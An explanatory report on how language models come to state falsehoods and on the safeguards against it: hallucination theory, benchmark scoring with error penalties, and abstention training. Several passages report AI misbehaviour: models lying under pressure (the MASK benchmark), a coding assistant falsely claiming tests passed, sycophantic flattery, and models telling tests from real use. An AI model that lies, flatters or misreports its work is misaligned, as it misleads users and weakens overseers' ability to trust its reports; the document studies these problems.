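# Can safeguards for truthful language model output keep pace with deployment?

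## What truthful output means and what the safeguards are

A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to continue a passage, one word or word fragment at a time. Chatbots, search assistants and coding tools run on such models. The models can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a plausible false statement presented as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that when researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a co-author of the underlying study, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

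Safeguards for truthful output are methods that developers and outside testers use to try to prevent false or misleading statements, catch them before they do harm, or tell readers that a machine wrote the text. Each method targets a particular property of the text, and these properties are easy to confuse.

### Four properties that come apart

A statement is true when it matches the facts. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true even if the model guessed it. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a widely used test of truthfulness, applies a strict version of this standard. A claim must be literally true of the real world, so the astrological claim "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that replies "No comment" to every question is therefore perfectly truthful but useless, so the test also scores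 how informative the answers are.

A statement is grounded when the documents that the model received or found support it. Suppose a model summarises a company's annual report and writes that sales rose by 4%. If the report gives that figure, the sentence is grounded, even if the company's accountants got the figure wrong and the sentence is false. A statement can also be true but not grounded, as when a model adds a correct fact that appears nowhere in the report. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) adopts a similar, existing distinction between factuality errors, which conflict with verifiable knowledge of the world, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with the supplied text or instructions.

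A model is honest when what it asserts matches what its own information supports. A model trained on text ending in 2024 may name a minister who has since resigned, and that answer is wrong but honest. A coding assistant that reports "all tests passed" without having run them is dishonest, even if the tests would have passed.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes lying from inaccuracy in a way that testers can use. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to say otherwise. A model is inaccurate when its belief is false. It lies when it says something that differs from its belief in order to make someone accept the statement. It makes an honest mistake when it states a false belief. A model can therefore lie even if its beliefs are accurate, and a model with false beliefs can accidentally say something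 true when it lies.

Accuracy and honesty can also move in opposite directions in practice. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy tended to rise with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60). They measured honesty with prompts designed to elicit lies, so the figures do not describe everyday conversation. They still show that greater knowledge does not by itself make a model less likely to mislead.

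Origin is also a separate matter from truth. It concerns whether a reader can establish that a machine wrote a text, and perhaps which machine. For example, a shop might publish a product description that carries a watermark, a statistical pattern that the model put into the wording as it generated the text. Whoever holds the key can confirm where the description came from, but the description may still give the wrong voltage.

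### From raw text to a released model

Developers build a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, this collection combined public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, according to Anthropic's system card for the model. As OpenAI points out, nothing in such a collection labels a statement as true or false, so the model learns what people tend to write. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge candidate answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes pretraining followed by this method for GPT-4. Capability gains increasingly come from work done after pretraining, according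 to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of researchers. When the developer judges the model ready, it releases the model with a system card, a report on its tests and their results.

System cards have grown long. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews them, says in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* that the card for Claude Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages. A card typically covers training data, capabilities, misuse and the model's conduct in tests, and includes findings on truthfulness. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported markedly less hallucination and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy) than in the previous Sonnet. Launch announcements usually contain much less detail. On its page for Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that the underlying model's level of misaligned behaviour, including deception, was low and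 similar to that of an earlier model, and referred readers to the card for the assessment.

A system card is a developer's account of its own product, and it can change after people have started using the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on September 3, the same day as the model and a shorter *Safety overview* (2026). Six days later, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations. In the amended version, OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Anyone who relies on a card to judge truthfulness has to keep that caution in mind and check which version they are reading.

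### The safeguards and when they act

In an update on technical safeguards, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) separates methods that developers apply while building a model from those they apply during its evaluation, integration into a product or use. Safeguards for truthful output include both kinds.

| Safeguard | What it does | Property it serves | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
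| Training | Rewards correct answers and admissions of ignorance | Truth; honesty about uncertainty | Before release, largely in post-training |
| Checking | Compares the claims in an answer with documents or other evidence | Truth; grounding | After the model drafts an answer, before the reader gets it |
| Honesty tests | Look for statements that contradict the model's own information or misreport its work | Honesty | Mostly before release |
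| Watermarks | Put a detectable statistical pattern into the text | Known origin | While the model generates the text |
| Detectors | Estimate whether a machine wrote text that carries no mark | Known origin | After the text has begun to circulate |

Unlike the other safeguards in the table, honesty tests change nothing by themselves. Their value depends on how a developer responds to a bad result, such as by training the model further, delaying its release or reporting it in the system card. Watermarks also depend on cooperation, because only whoever runs the model can add them. Detectors don't need that cooperation, but they have to infer from style whether a model wrote the text. Neither watermarks nor detectors help a reader who already knows that a chatbot wrote an answer and wants to know whether it is correct.

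### Where the aim came from

Two publications from the autumn of 2021, when OpenAI's GPT-3 was the leading public model, set out much of this programme. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) asked how society should limit the harm from AI "lies", meaning falsehoods that some process actively selects for. Social norms and laws against defamation, perjury and fraud restrain human speakers. Evans and colleagues argued that AI systems could be held to more precise standards, and proposed that they avoid "negligent falsehoods", roughly, statements that a system could feasibly have recognised as too likely to be false. Such a rule is more practical than a ban on lying because nobody has to prove that the system intended to deceive. They also called for institutions to evaluate systems before and after deployment, and for developers to train explicitly for truthfulness.

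TruthfulQA measures how truthfully a model answers 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues discarded candidate questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, then added others without that filter. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access. Only 21% of that model's answers were both true and informative.

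The finding that drew the most attention was that larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 produced "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative, while the largest output the superstition that you get seven years of bad luck.

Lin and colleagues proposed that false answers have two sources. Some come from failing to learn the training text well enough, as when GPT-3 multiplied 1,241 by 123 and got 14,812 (the product is 152,643). Larger models should make fewer of these errors. They should, however, more often repeat falsehoods they have learned from the text, such as superstitions. To test this idea, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into plain trivia of the same form. Larger models did better on the altered questions,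 which makes it unlikely that phrasing alone caused their errors on the originals.

Later training changed that trend. OpenAI reported that pretrained GPT-4 was only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5 but improved greatly after post-training. By early 2025, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* noted that the most capable models now often scored highest, and that the old trend no longer seemed to hold even for models without post-training. Pretrained models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, which the paper attributed to post-training that targets truthfulness.

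It is less clear how much size itself still matters. In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) compared 63 pretrained models and found that reasoning ability and truthfulness traded off only below a critical size of about 3.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The uncertainty interval runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion. GPT-3, with 175 billion, was far above that range and was still the least truthful of its family, so growth alone cannot explain the reversal. Amin's results suggest that careful selection of training data is a better explanation. It shifted the critical size considerably, and one model of about a billion parameters matched others ten times larger that were trained on ordinary web text.

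Ren and colleagues caution against reading the higher scores as a gain in honesty. A model can do well on TruthfulQA because it knows more, and the TruthfulQA paper acknowledges that the test depends on background knowledge as well as on what it calls a truthful orientation.

### How safeguards fall behind

Commercial schedules determine how quickly new models and new uses for them appear. FBC News' *OpenAI unveils Astra AI model with improved speed, new concerns* (2026), which covered the launch of GPT-6 Astra, described developers as racing to deploy ever more advanced models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and Mowshowitz headed one part of that month's review, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, "Another Week Another Giant System Card". By September, Anthropic had replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1.

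Safeguards take longer to arrive because somebody has to develop them and test them on real models, and then companies have to adopt them, often giving up some speed or convenience. In a statement carried by AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, called the gap between technological progress and "our ability to implement effective safeguards" a critical challenge. The same release noted that hallucinations had become less common. Safeguards are therefore improving, but the question is whether they are improving fast enough for new models and uses. The lag is the gap between what companies deploy and what the safeguards can handle, and it can be expressed in time, coverage or error.

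Safeguards can lag behind deployment because no adequate method exists, as with abstention, where a model declines to answer or says "I don't know". Terven and colleagues trained a separate component to decide which answers from a mid-sized open model, Qwen3-14B, were safe to show. On one set of trivia questions, the system answered more questions than a simpler confidence filter did (30.9% against 20.2%), and a smaller share of its answers were wrong (14.5% against 23.0%). On a second set of questions, the same component scored worse than a system that never answers. They conclude that reliable abstention across datasets remains unresolved. Their experiment used one model and a small training budget, so a larger effort might do better, but a company could not depend on this version as it stands.

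A known method can also go unused. OpenAI argued in September 2025 that tests should penalise a confident error more than an admission of uncertainty, and noted that some school exams have long deducted marks for wrong answers. Yet most of the leaderboards developers used to compare their models counted only correct answers. More research would do little to change this, because the decision rests with the people who run the leaderboards and the companies that compete on them.

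Finally, a method already in use can become inadequate as models or their users advance. The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA had become a standard test when Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on it without seeing the questions. TruthfulQA's creators responded with a two-choice version and found that nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old one, which suggests that models had not been exploiting the flaw. But the new version did not fully fix the problem. The project page *Judging by the Cover* describes a basic statistical classifier that can distinguish true answers from false ones on the two-choice version, again without the questions, using six surface features such as word count and the number of negations.

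Tests of behaviour face a harder form of the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that reliable testing before release has become more difficult, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear largely able to make this distinction, though the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. If those effects grow, a good result on an honesty test will be weaker evidence of how the model treats its users.

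## Why models state falsehoods and how to score them

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, gives a mathematical account of why language models hallucinate. Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech released an earlier version as a preprint in September 2025. They trace false statements to two causes. Pretraining fits a model to a distribution of text, which makes errors about certain facts almost unavoidable at that stage. The tests that developers use afterwards reward guessing, so there is little incentive to remove those errors in post-training. The claim about pretraining is a theorem with explicit assumptions, but the claim about tests is an argument about incentives and needs evidence of how models and developers respond to them.

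### Judging statements and generating them

The theorem compares writing a statement with judging one. Suppose a program must sort statements such as "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1" into valid statements and errors. Half come from the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of mistakes, and half are picked at random from all the plausible errors. A language model can do this sorting without further training because it assigns a probability to every possible statement. If there are |E| plausible errors, the sorting rule accepts a statement if its probability is above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise.

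Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that sorts badly in this way must also generate errors:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error, and the misclassification rate is how often the sorting rule gets a statement wrong. |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training distribution those statements make up.

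The bound follows from the two ways of sorting wrongly. If the rule accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, so the error will turn up in generated text. If the rule rejects a valid statement, the model has put too little probability on something true. The missing probability goes to errors unless a great many valid statements absorb it or the model is badly calibrated. The bound includes a factor of two because valid statements and errors each carry half the weight in the sorting task.

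Both subtracted terms are usually small. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and at most two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is at most about half a percentage point. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model gave its accepted statements too much or too little total probability, multiplying their probabilities by a single factor would bring its predictions closer to the training text, which is what training optimizes for. Kalai and colleagues cite measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the pretrained model's confidence closely matched how often it was right. The match was worse after reinforcement learning.

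### Facts that appear once

A model can learn to spell because spelling has patterns. Birthdays have none, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday can't work it out. The number of errors therefore depends on how much the training text leaves out, which nobody can observe directly.

Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much a sample leaves out. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only member of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. By the same reasoning, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a base model (a model after pretraining only) to be wrong on at least 20% of birthdays. The model may have memorised the birthdays that appear once, but their share is used to estimate how many others the text never mentions.

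The supplement to the *Nature* version connects this estimate to the sorting task. Since the model never saw the missing birthdays, the mathematics is the same as if those dates were drawn at random after training. No sorting rule can do better than chance on them, so any rule misclassifies half. The bound doubles this error rate, which gives the full share of missing birthdays.

"At least 20%" is a rounded figure. The full result holds with a probability of at least 99%, and it subtracts the calibration error δ, a term that depends on the number of wrong answers, and a statistical margin of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the lower bound is about 18%. With one million, the margin alone lowers the bound by almost 12 percentage points. The error rate also weights each person by how often the training text raises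 the question, so a user who asks only about obscure people should expect more errors than the average suggests.

Kalai and colleagues also describe a model that comes close to the bound. It memorises every birthday in its training text. For anyone else, it outputs "I don't know" exactly as often as the text would and otherwise picks a date at random. It is perfectly calibrated in the sense of the theorem, yet its error rate is close to the share of facts that appear once. People seldom write that they don't know somebody's birthday, so a model that imitates their writing seldom outputs "I don't know" and makes errors by guessing instead.

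The result assumes that the facts are random and independent, and that each can be written only one way. Mistakes in the training text, or several ways of wording the same fact, would probably push the error rate higher. The independence assumption matters more, because a model can often infer facts such as someone's nationality from other details, so the calculation for birthdays doesn't carry over directly.

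Other errors come from a poor model rather than a missing fact. When Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Models process text in chunks, here D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Better reasoning can remove this sort of error, but it can't recover a birthday that wasn't in the training data.

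### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" about facts it hasn't learned, but the usual scoring discourages this because it gives points only for correct answers. If a correct answer earns one point and a model has a 10% chance of getting a date right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns none. The same is true at any chance above zero, where guessing always has the higher average score.

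Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. They included GPQA (science), SWE-bench (coding) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many disciplines). Nine marked answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, used a scale from 1 to 10, but under its marking guide "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

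Accuracy alone does not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate but made almost three times as many errors. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, the newer model would score −4 per 100 questions and the older model −51.

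Kalai and colleagues propose choosing the penalty from a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns none, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that has a probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The preprint lists this penalty as 2, which doesn't fit its own formula.) A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 60% it expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should abstain. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9.

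Penalties for errors are an old idea. Kalai and colleagues add that the penalty should be written in the question, which they call an "open rubric". When the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses often does best if the penalty is low, and one that often declines to answer does best if it is high, so developers will disagree about which penalty is fair. When the penalty is given, one model can adapt and do well whatever the penalty is. They also want these rules in the main tests developers already compete on, including SWE-bench, because a separate hallucination test is easy to ignore.

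The case for penalizing failed attempts is less clear in coding tests. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced a knowledge test from the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, argues that models should never make up facts, but that an attempt that might fail is still useful in work such as writing new software features. That is reasonable where automated tests will catch a bad change, but less so where someone installs the change on trust. The right penalty therefore depends on who would notice the error and how much it would harm them. Kalai and colleagues accept that a general test can't match every such case, which is one reason they would rather announce a somewhat arbitrary threshold than search for the ideal one.

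For the *Nature* version, they tested the open rubric experimentally. OpenAI's guide to *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"* describes the design. Four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Under a closed rubric, the prompt contained only the question, and the experimenters scored the same answers with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. Under the open rubric, the prompt also stated the penalty, so the model could adjust its behaviour. Comparing the two shows the effect of stating the penalty.

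As a simple remedy, the experimenters also asked each question twice and replaced the answer with "I don't know" if the two responses disagreed. This should catch guesses that vary, like the three different birthdays a chatbot gave for Kalai, but it can't catch a false answer that the model repeats every time. The whole experiment cost about $2,800, so other testers could afford to repeat it.

There is independent evidence that models also respond to stated rules that encourage guessing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, runs a version of SimpleQA to measure how much models know. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* reports that in August 2026 the group began telling models that wrong answers carried no penalty and that it wanted their best guess. Among the models it retested, the average share of questions they declined fell from 15% to under 1%. One short instruction can almost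 eliminate abstention, but getting a model to abstain on the right questions is harder because it has to identify which of its answers are doubtful.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Some researchers have argued that no training or scoring method can eliminate hallucination. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) support this with a diagonal argument. They number all the models in a family and all possible questions, then choose the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's output, the answer to question 2 differs from the outputs of models 1 and 2, and so on. Each model is then wrong on the question that shares its number and on every question after it.

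The proof needs an endless supply of questions, and it lets the mathematician choose the correct answers specifically so that the models get them wrong. It also counts any response other than the correct answer, including "I don't know", as a hallucination.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses a similar diagonal argument and adds other limits. No program can decide for every computer program whether it will eventually stop, a finite model can't store unlimited information, and learning rare facts takes an impractical amount of data. These results assume that the model must answer every question. They show that no model can answer everything correctly, which doesn't mean that every model must state falsehoods.

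Kalai and colleagues reply with the counterexample of a program that answers questions using only a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. Such a program would never hallucinate. This is consistent with their theorem, which rules out error-free answers only for a model that stays close to the distribution of its training text. The program isn't designed to reproduce that distribution, so it has a large δ. A pretrained model does stay close to the distribution, but post-training can move it away.

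The counterexample shows that a model can avoid hallucinating, but it doesn't show that such a model can be useful. Its builder knows exactly what the database contains, whereas no one has a list of what a large language model has learned. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and by Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), which found that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Developers therefore have to decide how many correct answers they will give up, by having the model abstain, to avoid a false one.

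### How the measure changes the ranking

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures that choice with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which dropped questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three main figures. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that a model answers correctly. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of questions answered wrongly, a penalty of 1 per error. The hallucination rate is wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including abstentions and partial answers. It estimates how often a model makes something up when it doesn't have the right answer.

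Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference between these figures is the share of questions it gets wrong, about 12%. It did not answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon answers only about 48% correctly, but its hallucination rate is about 4%. The table compares the two models and adds the scores they would get with Kalai and colleagues' larger penalties. The figures are approximate, except for Fable 5.2's accuracy and net score and Argon's hallucination rate.

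| Measure | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (accuracy) | 79% | 48% |
| Wrong | 12% | 2% |
| Abstained or partly answered | 9% | 50% |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 4% |
| Net score (penalty of 1) | 67 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 43 | 42 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | −29 | 29 |

Fable 5.2 scores well above Argon when the penalty for errors is low, and well below it when the penalty is high. They are almost level at a penalty of 3, which corresponds to a threshold of 75%. A journalist looking for leads, who will check each one before using it, should prefer Fable 5.2 because it supplies many more correct answers. A company whose software copies answers straight into customers' records has more reason to choose Argon, whose definite answers are wrong about one time in 25, compared with about one in eight for Fable 5.2. The company would need another way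 to handle the half of the questions that Argon leaves open, such as a search or a member of staff. The comparison scores the models' existing answers. If a prompt stated a high penalty, Fable 5.2 might abstain more often and close some of the gap.

Fable 5.2's hallucination rate of 57% means that when it failed to answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 57% of the time rather than declining to answer. It doesn't mean that 57% of all its answers were false. The questions are deliberately hard, so neither model's rate predicts how often it would be wrong in ordinary use.

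The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.2 currently gets 12 wrong and leaves nine unanswered, so its hallucination rate is 12 out of 21, or 57%. If it learned the answers to five of those nine, its accuracy would rise to 84%, but its hallucination rate would also rise, to 12 out of 16, or 75%. A weak model can get a low rate by abstaining often. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate on the current list, at 8%. Anyone choosing a model by its hallucination rate also needs to see its accuracy.

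Artificial Analysis includes both measures in its main ranking. In version 5.0, AA-Omniscience accuracy makes up 10% of the total score, and another 5% depends on how rarely the model hallucinates (Raschka, *AA Intelligence Index*). A leaderboard of general ability thus gives models some credit for declining to answer, as Kalai and colleagues wanted.

Models might also do well on a published test because its questions are in their training data. Artificial Analysis published 600 of the original questions and kept the rest private. When it compared the public and private questions in version 1.1 across 86 models, the net scores differed by only 0.2 points on average. This is good evidence that the public questions haven't distorted the ranking so far.

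### What other tests measure

*SimpleQA Verified* also tests what a model knows without looking anything up. Google built the 1,000-question set by repairing OpenAI's SimpleQA, which contained wrong reference answers and leaned heavily towards certain topics, according to *SimpleQA Verified* (2025). A model's F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions it answers correctly and the share of its attempted answers that are correct. This kind of average stays low if either figure is low.

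The F1 score penalizes guessing, but only mildly. On the original SimpleQA figures, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score about 30% and o4-mini about 24%, even though o4-mini has the higher accuracy. But a guess raises the F1 score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the model's current score, so a model scoring 60% gains by answering any question on which it is more than 30% sure.

Epoch AI reports plain accuracy on the same questions, so it added an instruction encouraging models to guess. Before that, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%, so their accuracy figures reflected caution as well as knowledge. The new figures better measure what models know, but they don't show how a model would respond to a user who would rather hear "I don't know" than a guess. Google's F1 scores and Epoch's accuracy figures are not interchangeable, although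 both appear under the name SimpleQA Verified.

FACTS covers more kinds of task. Its four tests check answers to questions about images, answers from memory, answers that require a web search, and answers that must stick to a supplied document. Google DeepMind (2025) calculates the overall score as the average accuracy across the four. At the launch in December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with 68.8%. The average can hide a weakness that matters to a particular user. A law firm that only wants summaries of its own files should look at the supplied-document score, since a model could make up for a poor result there by doing well on images.

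The summary test run by Vectara, a company that sells search and answer-checking software, measures only grounding. Vectara tells a model to summarise each of more than 7,700 articles without using outside knowledge. An automatic checker then scores each summary between 0 and 1 for consistency with the article. The hallucination rate is the percentage of completed summaries that score below 0.5. Refusals don't count towards the rate, so Vectara also publishes the share of articles that each model summarised.

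When Vectara introduced this version in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. The much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. These percentages can't be compared with those from AA-Omniscience, because they are shares of all completed summaries rather than of responses that were not correct. They also depend on the checker, a Vectara product that can make mistakes. A summary that repeats an error in the article still passes.

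## Training a model to be accurate and to admit ignorance

After pretraining, a model imitates its training text, in which people seldom write "I don't know". Post-training can change this, but the result depends on what the developer rewards: answers that people like, answers with few false claims, declining to answer questions the model would get wrong, or realistic statements of confidence.

### Learning from preferences

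Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with comparisons. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r, and in the usual version the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 88%. The chat model then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

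No step in this loop checks facts. Raters can reward truth only as far as they recognise it, and someone who doesn't know the answer may prefer a confident paragraph to a hesitant one. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that five leading assistants of the time were all sycophantic. In the comparison data, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered its users.

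Preference training can also reduce errors on one set of questions while increasing them on others. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used it as a baseline, training Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on a set of factual questions called CRAG. When the model answered from memory, its wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 35.3% of CRAG questions but rose on three question sets it had not trained on, for example from 49.2% to 60.8% on Natural Questions. With documents to consult, the trained model made fewer errors on all four sets.

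A simpler method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains directly on preference pairs. Wei and colleagues built pairs that favoured "I don't know" on questions the model could not answer. A single round left wrong answers on CRAG at about 44%. Three rounds with fresh answers reduced them to 29.5%, but a fourth raised them to 33.9%.

### Fine-tuning on facts

Training a model on questions with their correct answers, seemingly the most direct way to make it more accurate, can make it less accurate when the answers are new to it. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024), the model learned new facts slowly, and as it learned them, it hallucinated more about other things. A plausible reason is that such examples train the model to answer whether or not it has the knowledge to support an answer.

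Wei and colleagues' results fit this explanation. After ordinary fine-tuning on CRAG answers, Llama's wrong answers from memory rose from 53.1% to 75.2%, averaged over the four question sets, and it never abstained. A test that reports only accuracy can miss such an increase in wrong answers. The same training raised the accuracy of another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 38.6% to 40.9% when it had documents to consult, but it also raised the model's wrong answers from 46.5% to 59.1%.

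Developers can instead train a model on the best of its own answers. A program splits each answer into single claims, checks them against a source, and scores the answer by the share of claims the source supports. The developer then trains the model to favour high-scoring answers. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) tested an existing method of this kind on Skywork-OR1-7B, a small model that reasons before answering. On 300 SimpleQA questions, wrong answers fell from 76.3% to 43.3%, refusals rose from 21.3% to 56.3%, and correct answers fell from about 2% to almost none.

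On 300 questions from a Chinese version of the test, wrong answers rose from 67% to 68%. But when the experimenters sampled five answers per question instead of one, wrong answers fell from 57.9% to 40.6%. A single run on a few hundred questions is therefore weak evidence about whether an improvement carries over.

### Rewarding abstention

TruthRL, the method that Wei and colleagues propose, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For each training question, the model writes a group of answers, and another language model compares them with a reference answer. The training algorithm then calculates each answer's advantage:

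advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer. If both score −1 as failures, both have an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from them. Under TruthRL, the abstention scores 0 and the wrong answer −1, which gives them advantages of +1 and −1. If the other answer had been correct, the abstention would have scored below average, and training would have made it less likely.

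This mechanism needs each group to include both attempted answers and abstentions. Terven and colleagues point out that when every response in a group is an attempted answer, raising the penalty for answering lowers all the rewards equally and leaves the advantages unchanged. A model that never abstains during training therefore gets no push towards abstaining.

When Llama could consult web pages on the CRAG benchmark, training with TruthRL cut its wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its accuracy from 48.8% to 56.6%. Abstentions rose from about 8% to 24%. When the training rewarded only correctness, the model reached 60.3% accuracy but answered 39.5% of questions wrong. Compared with that version, TruthRL produced about four fewer correct answers per 100 questions, but also 20 fewer wrong ones.

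Training removes a larger share of correct answers when the model gets few questions right to begin with. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several linked facts, Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory and got 76.7% wrong before training and 5.3% afterwards. Its correct answers also fell by more than half, from 7.9% to 3.6%.

Developers can shift the balance between answering and abstaining by changing the reward for abstaining. When that reward is 0, answering earns a higher expected reward than abstaining if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The table shows the break-even probability for three abstention rewards, along with Llama's results on CRAG.

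| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance, but they judge this by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones, which is the same rule they used to train that version. If each abstention were worth half a point to the user, the version trained with a reward of +0.5 would score higher (51.6 against 49.2).

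A reward for correct final answers can also reinforce bad reasoning. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, a model was asked how many times the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year. It found no document that mentioned a win and concluded that the answer was zero. The grader gave this correct answer full marks, but the same reasoning would fail whenever the documents left out a win.

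KnowRL therefore checks the reasoning as well. A grading model splits the reasoning into individual claims, compares them with a knowledge base, and adds to the reward the share of claims that the knowledge base supports. The model also gets 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for refusing and −1 for a wrong answer, and gains or loses 1 point for formatting. Leaving aside the reasoning score, answering earns more on average than refusing only when the chance of being right is above two thirds.

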